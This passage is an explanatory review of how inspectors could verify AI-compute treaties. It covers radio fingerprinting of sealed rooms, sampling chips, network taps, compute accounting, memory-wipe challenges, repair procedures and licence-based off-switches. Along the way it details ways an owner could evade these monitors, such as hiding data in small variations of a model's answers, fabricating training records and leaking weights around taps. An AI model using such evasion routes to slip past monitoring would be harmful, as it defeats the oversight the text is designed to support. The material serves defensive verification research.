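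Monitoring has to protect the owner's secrets, which limits what it can report. In Cankaya's design, the radio and sound sensors send only an alarm, and only when they detect a violation. Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, radar and accelerometers, which could detect someone opening a rack but not the calculations on the chips. They also think human inspectors would learn little of value from walking through a data centre, since they would mostly see the layout, equipment and cables they had come to check. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at much more sensitive sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

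This kind of monitoring would help most against physical attacks, because a continuous record would show who opened a server and when. It would not help against software-only attacks such as Fabricked.

People can also be bribed, threatened or loyal to the wrong side. Cankaya suggests guards and inspection teams with mixed backgrounds, so that members watch each other. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could readily confirm that a building is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but would find it harder to confirm that it can protect a model's weights from theft.

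### Checking a sealed room by radio

The building's owner controls the rooms where the cameras are and might feed the inspectors old footage. The IAEA requires its equipment to authenticate its data, usually with cryptography. But that puts a secret key inside a device on the owner's premises, much like an attestation key.

In Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, the room itself takes the place of the key. Johannes Tobisch had also worked on the radio system for server cases, and this experiment applied the idea to a steel shipping container measuring 6 by 2.2 by 2.1 metres. The researchers put empty steel drums in it to stand in for stored weapons. They added two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on a motor with 200 positions. As in the server case, the signal serves as a fingerprint of everything inside, but here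 turning the mirrors changes it. It works like this:

1. During a single visit, the inspectors install the equipment, seal the room, set the mirrors to many random combinations and record the signal for each. They keep this list secret.
2. From then on they send the owner one combination at a time, perhaps once a minute.
3. The owner's equipment turns the mirrors, measures the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz and returns the result within a short deadline.
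4. The inspectors compare the result with their list and never use that combination again. They also send combinations that aren't on the list, and the owner can't tell which answers they are able to check.

The comparison uses the distance

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₁₀₀ − b₁₀₀)²)

where the a's are the recorded signal strengths and the b's are the new ones. Temperature, humidity and noise mean that d is never exactly zero. The researchers measured this natural variation over four weeks and set the alarm at three standard deviations above its average. Moving one drum by about a millimetre was enough to cross that line. Moving it by 7.5 millimetres changed the signal as much as taking it away.

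An owner who wants to empty the room has to answer the challenges some other way. The owner can't record every answer in advance, because there are about 10^18 combinations of mirror positions, even after grouping positions that give similar signals. The researchers estimated that simulating the radio waves accurately would require solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, a thousand times more unknowns than in the largest simulations they knew of. Building an exact copy of the room would also be very hard, and inspectors could make it harder by leaving something like crumpled foil inside.

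Machine learning came closest to defeating the system. The owner can operate the mirrors between challenges, collect examples and train a model to predict the signal. The best neural network, trained on about a million examples, failed against 16 to 20 mirrors. Tobisch and colleagues extrapolated that it would succeed against 20 mirrors with 11 million examples, which would take about eight weeks to collect. A system meant to last for years would therefore need more mirrors than the prototype. The secret list is less of a constraint. One checkable challenge a minute for a year would use 525,600 mirror combinations, which the inspectors could record in about two and a half days at 0.4 seconds each.

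The researchers mention data centres as a possible use, but their container held objects that stay still. In a working server hall, fans spin, technicians walk around and parts get replaced, and any of these would probably look like tampering. The method seems better suited to chips in storage, such as those a state has agreed to take out of use. Even there, every authorised entry would require another visit to record a new list.

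### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors have to return to a hall full of running servers and examine some of the machines. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every AI chip often, because there are already millions. They would have inspectors check the hardware thoroughly once at the start, recheck it after repairs or when something looks suspicious, and carry out random inspections.

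The IAEA calculates the size of a random sample with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of altered ones the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they accept of missing all of them. Take Gloria Z's site with 10,000 chips, and suppose the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, so that β is 0.05. If the owner has altered 100 chips, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705, and the inspectors need 296. If the owner has altered only 10, they need 2,589.

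The formula assumes that the inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it does so only with probability q, the inspectors need roughly n / q chips instead:

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Sample needed, 100 altered | Sample needed, 10 altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 296 | 2,589 |
| 90% | 328 | 2,877 |
| 50% | 591 | 5,178 |
| 25% | 1,181 | More than the whole site |

In the last case, inspecting all 10,000 chips would still leave the chance of detection at 94%.

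These figures are valid only if misses are random. An owner who knows how the inspection works will choose an alteration that it can't detect, and then q is zero and no sample is large enough. Inspectors would do better to use several methods and keep the owner from knowing which chips will get the most thorough one. The IAEA similarly divides a sample between quick tests, which detect a container that is mostly empty, and precise ones, which detect a small shortfall.

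Whether inspecting 296 chips is enough depends on what the owner could do with the altered ones. Gloria Z calculated that 100 hidden chips would need about 100 days to reach the proposed treaty threshold, so 10 would need about three years. Repeated samples of about 300 look adequate for enforcing that threshold. But Harack and colleagues point out that a single altered chip might be enough to get inside a protected cluster and copy sensitive data, and random sampling would probably miss it. A 95% chance of finding one altered chip in 10,000 requires inspecting 9,500.

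Larger sites raise a similar problem. Cankaya notes that the sample needed to rule out a given percentage of violations doesn't grow with the amount of hardware. About 300 clean results give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the chips are altered, whether there are 10,000 chips or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a large secret cluster. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips among a million, inspectors would need to examine about 29,500.

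The inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves and stop the owner from swapping the chosen chips before the inspection, which is a good reason to freeze the hall first. With eight GPUs to a server, 296 randomly chosen chips would be spread over roughly 270 of the site's 1,250 servers, so the inspectors would have to open more than a fifth of them.

### What an inspector can examine

The simplest inspection is to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking each chip's unique identifier against a list, which would reveal missing chips and careless substitutions. But a serial number on a label is easy to copy. For a registry that inspectors update only in person, Harack and colleagues mention glitter as a cheap way to give each chip a random pattern.

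With the server open, inspectors can compare its boards and cables with a reference photograph. They could probably find an interposer this way. They can also plug in their own equipment and request an attestation on the spot.

None of this reveals a change inside the chip. To find one, a laboratory images the top layer with a scanning microscope, removes that layer, images the next, and so on down to the transistors. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues say the resulting map could in theory let someone inspect the whole design, but that it is unclear how feasible this is. The inspectors would also need something to compare the map with, and chip companies guard their designs closely. Comparing the sampled chips with one another might expose a few that someone altered later, but not a flaw that the manufacturer put into all of them.

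Some changes might escape even a full scan. Cankaya cites researchers who built a malicious circuit by changing only the dopants, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so the change was nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope.

Scanning also destroys the chips, so they are a large part of the cost. If each one costs $30,000, a sample of 296 is worth about $9 million, or 3% of the value of all the site's chips, excluding laboratory costs. A sample of 2,589 would be worth $78 million, or 26%. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Assuming a perfect scan, inspectors who destroyed 1% of the chips would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 100 were altered,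 and a 10% chance if only 10 were.

Older and simpler chips are much easier to check. Harack and colleagues report that laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with large features, which is one reason to build monitoring devices from simple parts rather than trust the AI chips themselves.

Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, with labour as the main constraint. Ansari also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of hardware samples, and Brundage and colleagues judge it not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

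### Deterring a covert adversary

A 63% chance of detection would be a poor result for a lock, but it might be enough to prevent cheating. Cankaya takes the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. The threat of discovery deters such a party when

p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the gain from cheating. If being caught would cost a state five times what it hoped to gain, any p above 20% should deter it. The IAEA's usual levels for random sampling aim for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%. At the site with 100 altered chips, these would require samples of 23, 70 and 228.

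The chance of detection also grows over time, because a hidden training run has to stay hidden at every inspection. If each monthly visit has a 10% chance of finding something, the chance over a year is 72%. Independent kinds of evidence combine in the same way, which is much of the case for the six largely independent layers that Baker and colleagues propose. Three layers that each had a 40% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 78% chance.

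This reasoning has a weakness on each side of the inequality. Deterrence depends on the state's own estimate of p, and rehearsing on copies of the monitoring equipment can lower that estimate. Cankaya points out that an attacker has to keep the monitor producing believable results, because the verifier would notice if it were switched off. An owner can't learn from rehearsal which chips the inspectors will draw, but can learn whether an inspection would recognise the alteration. If it wouldn't, it no longer matters which chips are drawn.

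The size of C depends on politics, and it shrinks if the accused state can plausibly blame a malfunction. If C is smaller than G, even the certainty of being caught won't deter anyone. That might be the case for a government that believed a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, or that had already decided to leave the agreement. Inspections could still warn the other side, and the warning would be more useful the sooner it came. This is why the IAEA bases how often it inspects each kind of material on how quickly it needs to detect a diversion.

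### What existing hardware allows

In the Oxford Martin study, Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification, even though they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for instance, that developers could split the training of a large model among many small data centres, and that treaties might have to cover secret military uses. They conclude that states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool computing resources for a shared project. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could within about five years if governments made a serious effort. They expect only limited progress in verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

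One of the two schemes for data centres uses chips already on sale. The trusted execution environments in NVIDIA's recent GPUs would produce hashes of the code and data they process. The owner would later submit the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would check whether the originals matched the hashes and followed the rules, without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

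Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a capable state might find flaws in these environments, so they assume that both sides inspect all the hardware at the start and monitor it continuously afterwards. After TEE.fail, the scheme would depend even more heavily on the guards and cameras. Their other scheme moves the hashing out of the AI chips and into separate devices on the network. They think engineers might be able to design, build and install these devices in as little as several months.

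## Measuring the work from outside the chip

Guards and cameras can't show what a server is computing, and an attestation covers only one virtual machine. The operator can start an unreported virtual machine beside the approved one, which can't detect it because the hardware isolates the two. Gloria Z calls this difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring a whole chip a "gaping hole".

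If the declared work appears to occupy all 10,000 GPUs in Gloria Z's example but really leaves 1% of the capacity free, the owner has 10^17 operations a second to use in secret. Reaching the proposed treaty threshold takes

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. With 10% of the capacity it would take less than 12 days.

Inspectors could look for this hidden work without relying on the chip's own reports, for example by measuring the traffic on its cables, the electricity it draws and how quickly it can return data from memory. Baker and colleagues call these off-chip methods. Inspectors could apply many of them to chips already in use, and a stolen attestation key wouldn't help the owner defeat them. But inspectors would have to infer what a chip is doing from these indirect measurements.

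### Hashing the traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep timestamped records of trading. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world, and giving the verifier only hashes. Together with Cankaya's wider design, the process would work like this:

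1. The tap hashes the contents of everything that enters or leaves, in small groups of messages, and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. The owner keeps the original data and a list of the work that produced it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated computer cluster that both sides monitor.
4. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the declared work and compares the results.
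5. Only a short verdict leaves the cluster.

The owner can't change the data after the tap has hashed it, and doesn't know in advance which hashes the verifier will pick. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the owner fails the check.

The taps don't stop a hidden program from running, but they make it hard to get the results out. Suppose a secret training run produces a model of one terabyte, and the site sends out 100 gigabits a second, a typical capacity for one link at the edge of a data centre. That is 1,080 terabytes a day, so the model would be 0.09% of one day's traffic. If a share p of the traffic has no honest explanation and the verifier checks k random pieces, the chance of finding at least one bad piece is

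P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks a day, the chance is about 95%, assuming a re-run exposes every bad piece. Sending the model out slowly doesn't help the owner, because the verifier makes more checks in the meantime. A site with ten such links would need ten times as many checks.

The owner could keep the secret model inside the data centre and use it to answer customers in place of the declared one. Re-running the declared model should then give different answers from the ones customers received. A hidden program is harder to catch if its output is very small. One that spent months looking for flaws in a rival's software, for example, might need to send out only a few kilobytes. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block every bit, and they leave this case to other methods.

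### Messages inside permitted traffic

The owner may control the servers and also some of the customers who receive their answers, so the two ends can agree on a code. Cankaya and colleagues considered several places to hide a message and estimated the leaks for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs:

| Hiding place | Countermeasure | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Spare fields in the headers of network messages | A device at the tap overwrites them | No figure given |
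| Timing and order of messages | The device sends messages on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order | Only what the owner can signal by opening and closing connections |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | Look for suspicious failure rates | About 1 kilobit a day |
| Small variations in the AI model's answers | Make re-runs exact | About 40 megabits a second |

Variation in answers is by far the biggest problem. AI chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the owner can choose among the tolerated answers to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token (a word or part of a word). At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the cluster could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Gloria Z's site could leak 2 megabits a second, which would take about 46 days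 for the same model. Both estimates assume that every GPU is fully busy and that the owner controls every answer.

This leak would nearly disappear if re-runs were exact. Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together) are the same. The owner would have to log these details. The verifier could then repeat the work on the same kind of chip, or on other hardware that imitates the chip's rounding. Cankaya has built a proof of concept for the imitation but hasn't optimised its speed. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as running one, so emulation might suit only very small samples.

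The design doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre. Customers' requests can contain almost anything, so the owner could still send instructions to a secret program.

### Taps between the chips

Taps inside the data centre would give a more direct view of the work. For inference, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside the group and the tap mostly picks up requests, answers and files. A training run may occupy the whole cluster, in which case the verifier has to monitor either the cluster's edge or the very fast links within it.

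Baker and colleagues estimate that links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and links between chips about a terabyte. Storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record only a sample of the traffic. The links between chips are also often proprietary, and a GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, so tapping these connections would mean redesigning the hardware.

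Another obstacle is that the link encryption tying a GPU to its server also hides the traffic from a tap. For the tap to work, the owner would have to disclose keys to the verification cluster or turn the encryption off, and either would weaken the protection the encryption provides.

Even with readable data, nobody yet has a complete method for showing that a cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and suggest either predicting the traffic from the declared code or reconstructing the code from the traffic.

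### Re-running a sample

A verifier can check whether a declaration is true by re-running part of the work. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. The verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and see whether this produces the later one. For inference, the verifier repeats a sample of requests.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work could have produced the result, but the owner may have fabricated the record with less computation. For example, the "training" code might overwrite the model with values prepared in advance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose adding tests that a fabricated record should fail. The verifier could require random starting values and a random order for the training data, and test whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data it was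 just trained on. Researchers have tested such defences only to a limited extent. A random order also cannot be fixed in advance when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

Re-running a random sample of segments is a poor way to detect a record that joins pieces of two different training runs, because only the join is false. If a run has 10,000 segments and one of them is the join, re-running 300 has a 3% chance of finding it. It would work better to check every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's values.

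The verifier needs fast chips for the re-runs but may not trust any that are fast enough. Cankaya's solution is to give an untrusted machine the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, so that a compromised machine can't simply copy it. A small, trusted computer then compares the two answers.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace this arrangement. The owner would prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of the declared requests were false. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

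Neither method detects work that the owner never declared. To detect it, the verifier also needs to know how much work the chips did in total.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates the total work that the chips did and checks whether the declared work adds up to it. Baker and colleagues describe three versions:

| Measurement | Comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
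| Hours that each chip was active | Hours that the declared work should have taken | Knowing how efficiently the owner could have run it |
| Electricity used, converted into operations | Operations in the declared work | Chips use different amounts of energy for different work |
| Pattern of power use or data traffic over time | Pattern expected from the declared work | The owner may be able to imitate the pattern in fewer hours |

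For the version based on hours, the time that the declared work explains is

T = D / (R × u)

where D is the number of declared operations, R is a chip's peak number of operations an hour, and u is the share of that peak that good engineers can achieve. The result depends heavily on u. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% and the owner's engineers secretly reach 44%. They can finish the declared work in 91% of the expected time and use the other 9% for something else, and the accounts will still balance. To detect a hidden 1%, the verifier would have to know u to within about 0.4 percentage points. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

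With electricity meters, the total number of operations between times t₁ and t₂ is

N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

where P is the power that the chips draw and e is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. P is easy to measure, but e changes with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so ordinary variation can be as large as the hidden share in Gloria Z's example.

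*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan by Lucid Computing, which develops verification tools, sets a target of at most 10% error when estimating an H100's work from its power use. An error of that size at Gloria Z's site could hide 1,000 GPUs. Averaging over many chips would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't correct a wrong estimate of e. Power meters could probably reveal a large hidden project, or show that supposedly idle chips were busy, but they don't yet seem able to detect a 1% diversion.

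The owner can also make the totals match by overstating the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe owners who report the same job twice or include calculations that contribute nothing. Searching for near-duplicates should catch the repeated job. The useless calculations are harder to find, because legitimate parts of a program can look wasteful.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that other owners might try to disguise AI work by changing the pattern of a computation so that a classifier doesn't recognise it as AI, or by splitting a job among several data centres so that no verifier sees its full size.

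Accounting can also make honest owners look suspicious. A company whose software is inefficient, or that gives up some throughput to answer customers faster, will use more chip-hours than the verifier expects. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an owner improve its software.

More meters give better estimates but cost more to install. A few standard meters could measure a whole building's electricity use, but the verifier would have to subtract the electricity used by cooling and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip's use might require a new part between the chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

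### Timed memory challenges

A hidden program needs memory as well as processing time. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a machine for data from unpredictable places in its memory and times the answers. The owner might free up local memory by keeping the requested data on another server, but according to Cankaya, fetching it from there takes about 1–2 microseconds, while a local read takes about 70–200 nanoseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, the timing varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the verifier should be able to detect the difference.

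Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on a network can tell one server's memory from another's. Ordinary network software would add more variation to the timing, and so could every switch between the device and the server. Most existing methods therefore put the timing device very close to the memory.

One such method, SAGE, tests whether data is on a GPU or somewhere else. As Cankaya describes it, a checksum program occupies all of the GPU's processing units and registers, so the data has to be in the GPU's main memory. A program protected by Intel's SGX times the GPU from the same server. This timer may be adequate in a guarded cloud, but the interposer attacks of 2025 defeated SGX's protection on several Intel server processors. A treaty would need a timer that doesn't rely on the owner's processor.

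A correct answer shows that the requested data is in memory, but it rules out other data there only if the requested data fills all the space.

### Filling the memory with random data

*Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification, describes experiments with this stronger test. The owner's machine fills its memory with data that the verifier can predict but the machine can't compress. The verifier then requests random pieces of the data, which the machine must return within a short time limit. If the answers are right and on time, the memory should have almost no room for anything else.

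Sending the data over a network would be slow. A full rack needs about 500 terabytes, which would take nearly three hours at 400 gigabits a second. Amodo instead has the machine generate the data from a short seed. The machine calculates a label for each position n using the labels of certain earlier positions, p₁ to p_k:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k))

A dishonest machine might discard a label and recalculate it when the verifier requests it. To prevent this, each label that the verifier can request must take more hashes to recalculate than the machine can perform before the deadline. Amodo assumed a one-millisecond deadline. The processor in its tests could perform 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo chose labels that need at least 65,536.

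The calculation produces many intermediate labels that the machine doesn't keep. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) this way would take the processor about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections reduces the wasted work and lets the machine fill many sections in parallel. Amodo estimates from tests on a server with H200 GPUs that wiping one tray of a GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

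Amodo tried the basic method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. On a larger machine, disks are the main difficulty. A drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes of writing and took more than an hour and a half to fill one terabyte. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might help.

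The machine also has to leave some memory alone, such as the space for the operating system and drivers. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than one gibibyte. All the connected machines have to be full at the same time, because a millisecond is long enough to fetch data from another server in the building, unless the inspectors disconnect the machines or set a much tighter deadline. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

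Wiping a site once a week would force a 116-day secret training run to save its progress before each wipe. A 43-minute wipe that skips the disks would take only 0.4% of the week, but the run's saved progress could survive on them. Wiping the disks as well would take at least 14% of the week at Amodo's estimated speed. Amodo is considering data centres that keep storage apart from the computing trays. A tap between the two could then record whatever the trays reloaded after a quick wipe.

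### Monitors for parties that distrust each other

A tap sees the owner's secrets, so the owner will worry that the verifier's equipment is spying. The verifier will worry that the owner has altered it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends making the tap simple enough to inspect physically and leaving the complicated analysis to a separate cluster. Cankaya and colleagues go further and remove the need for any processor that both sides trust. For the hashes, each side checks the other:

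1. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hash along an optical fibre.
2. A splitter gives the owner a copy of the signal. The owner calculates the same hash and checks that the verifier's processor has sent nothing else.
3. The owner's equipment receives the hash and sends it on with fresh light and new timing, which removes any message hidden in the original signal.
4. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which checks that the owner's equipment hasn't changed the hash.

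The only parts that both sides have to trust are optical ones that they can inspect: the splitters, and isolators that let light through in only one direction.

The device that overwrites message headers needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. The two sides therefore choose together. The owner's device picks a number a and the verifier's picks b. Each commits to its choice before either reveals it, and the header gets

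r = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If either side chose at random, the result is random, and neither side can control it.

For the cluster that re-runs the work, Cankaya wants at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains: one the owner trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All the sets receive the same data, and the cluster releases no verdict until their results agree. This protects both sides only if the computers don't share a flaw. A malicious computer could still leak one bit by forcing a disagreement, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they accept before investigating.

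Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built the tap device. Their Python simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a real link may carry 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have already rewritten headers at that speed with a programmable switch, so speed probably isn't the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want specialists to attack the design.

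### Fitting the monitors to real data centres

Precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Baker and colleagues note that one per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. Each device also needs guards, cameras or seals after installation, since the chips' owner could otherwise disconnect it or give it false readings.

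The owner might also send data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to keep such leaks below a kilobit a second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a password or a short message would take less than a second.

Development is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for re-running work. Lucid Computing plans to test a combination of methods on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute, alongside the institute's normal work. The institute will design the attacks without showing them to the company in advance, and the results will be public even if the defences fail.

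Lucid Computing's system combines the chips' own attestations with power readings and network data, so a cheating owner would have to make several kinds of evidence agree. The company reports that Amodo's review of the field rated the security of the re-run servers and the checks on tap installation as not on track, and that nobody had begun adversarial testing of the re-run systems. It also says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and checking that each one is installed correctly.

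## Repairs, false alarms and revoked keys

Seals, cameras, attestations and meters can all show that something about a server has changed, but in a large data centre this happens every day for innocent reasons. Servers crash and miss a challenge, technicians break seals to reach a faulty part, and new GPUs arrive with certificates that the verifier has never seen. The agreement wouldn't last long if the verifier treated every such event as cheating, but ignoring them all would always give a dishonest owner an excuse.

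### How often honest hardware fails

The most recent figures from a very large cluster come from Meta. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server holds eight GPUs, a fleet of 100,000 has 12,500 servers and could expect

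12.5 × 2.3 × 214 / 678 ≈ 9

such faults a day, or 3.3% of the fleet in a year. The true number may be higher, because some of the interruptions that Meta put down to PCIe devices also involved GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues also project a failure of some kind every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times the rate that the smaller job implies.

Many faults don't lead to a replacement. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that only 8 of 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs required a new part (five processors, two network cards and one GPU). By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair.

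| Basis | Rate | Daily number in a fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU faults in Meta's training job | 3.3% a year | 9 |
| Round figure for planning | 5% a year | 14 |
| Parts of all kinds replaced in *DumpsterCluster*, per GPU | 6.25% a year | 17 |
| IBM's hardware failures, if they apply per GPU | 2–5% a month | 66–164 |

Fourteen replacements a day seems a reasonable planning figure, but missing answers would be more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes power failures that made an entire fleet unusable, and network-card faults that looked like a stalled program because a bug in the communication software hid the error. A verifier would have received no answer in either case. The report also lists mismatched firmware as a minor fault, and that could make an honest machine fail a measurement check.

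Seals would also break during ordinary repairs. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), a paper on a large cloud company's network cards, reports that technicians fixed 63% of the faults in one type of card and 39% in another just by taking the card out and putting it back. Such a repair adds no new device to the verifier's list, but the technician would still have to break any seal that blocks access to the card.

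A faulty chip can also give a wrong answer without crashing. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and a verifier who re-ran the affected work would find that the results didn't match. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta checks for it. The GPUs in a server compare results, and the system removes the server from use if one GPU's result differs from all the others.

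### Replacing a part

Fourteen replacements a day would give a dishonest owner plenty of cover. If one in five of the "broken" GPUs actually worked, about 1,000 of them, or 1% of the fleet, could disappear within a year. A replacement procedure therefore has to track the old part as carefully as the new one. It might go like this:

1. The operator reports the fault before anyone opens the server, and names the server, the slot and the GPU's certificate.
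2. The verifier retires the old identity. Any later answer signed with that key raises an alarm.
3. The operator takes a new GPU from a sealed stock that inspectors have already checked. Once installed, it has to answer a new nonce.
4. Both sides sign a single record with the two certificates, the reason for the change, the time and the details of the new seal.
5. The old GPU goes into a sealed store until inspectors collect it, watch its destruction or receive confirmation that the manufacturer has it.

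At each visit, the inspectors could then check that

delivered = installed + spare + awaiting collection + destroyed or returned

The last step matters because a GPU with a retired identity can still compute. *Leto* (2026) points out that some memory errors end a program but leave the GPU able to run another one without a reset. The old GPUs in *DumpsterCluster* could serve a 70-billion-parameter language model.

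Spares need seals for the same reason. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis by the cluster-management software company Lablup, describes a site with 504 GPUs that kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve. At that ratio, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have nearly 4,800 in reserve. A month's supply at 14 a day is only about 420. Inspectors could check those in advance so that repairs wouldn't have to wait for an inspection.

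The record should also cover factory resets, because they give an Intel server a new platform identifier. Inspectors could send some of the discarded GPUs to a laboratory for destructive scanning, which would save the cost of destroying working ones. The discarded GPUs wouldn't be a random sample, though, because the owner would have chosen which ones to discard.

### Responding to a failed check

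The easiest response to a failed check is to repeat it. *Leto* cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one deployment in which automatic recovery dealt with 89 of 99 failures. Retries should be limited, however. Lablup recorded 12 series of automatic retries, totaling 73 attempts, and only a third of the series succeeded.

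Repeating a check gives a dishonest operator time to restore the approved software, so the verifier should keep a record of the first failure even if the second attempt passes. Restarting the server is worse because it erases whatever was in memory. Operators will naturally restart a machine to get it working again, even though an investigator would want it left untouched.

A compromise is to isolate the server by disconnecting it from the cluster but leaving it switched on. Inspectors could then connect their own equipment, examine the boards and seals, and request a new attestation on the spot. If 14 servers a day were isolated and each waited a week for an inspector, 784 GPUs would be idle at any time, or just under 1% of the fleet. The operator could probably accept that, but could not accept isolating every server that missed one answer.

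If the attestation key turns out to have been copied, or the device has vanished, the verifier should revoke the key and reject everything it signs from then on. Earlier reports also become doubtful, because it may be unclear when the theft happened. An owner who no longer needs to prove anything can still use the chip after the key is revoked.

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues set out in 2024, the chip would need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so the verifier or regulator could disable it by declining to issue the next one. According to Petrie and colleagues, this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block any shutdown signal sent to the chip.

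Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit works independently:

1. When the power comes on, the circuit's usage allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a nonce, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The circuit checks the signature and increases its allowance.
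5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data.

The circuits hold only the authority's public key, so they contain no secret to extract. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version, which would be quicker to introduce but might have a single weak point that a sophisticated physical attack could exploit.

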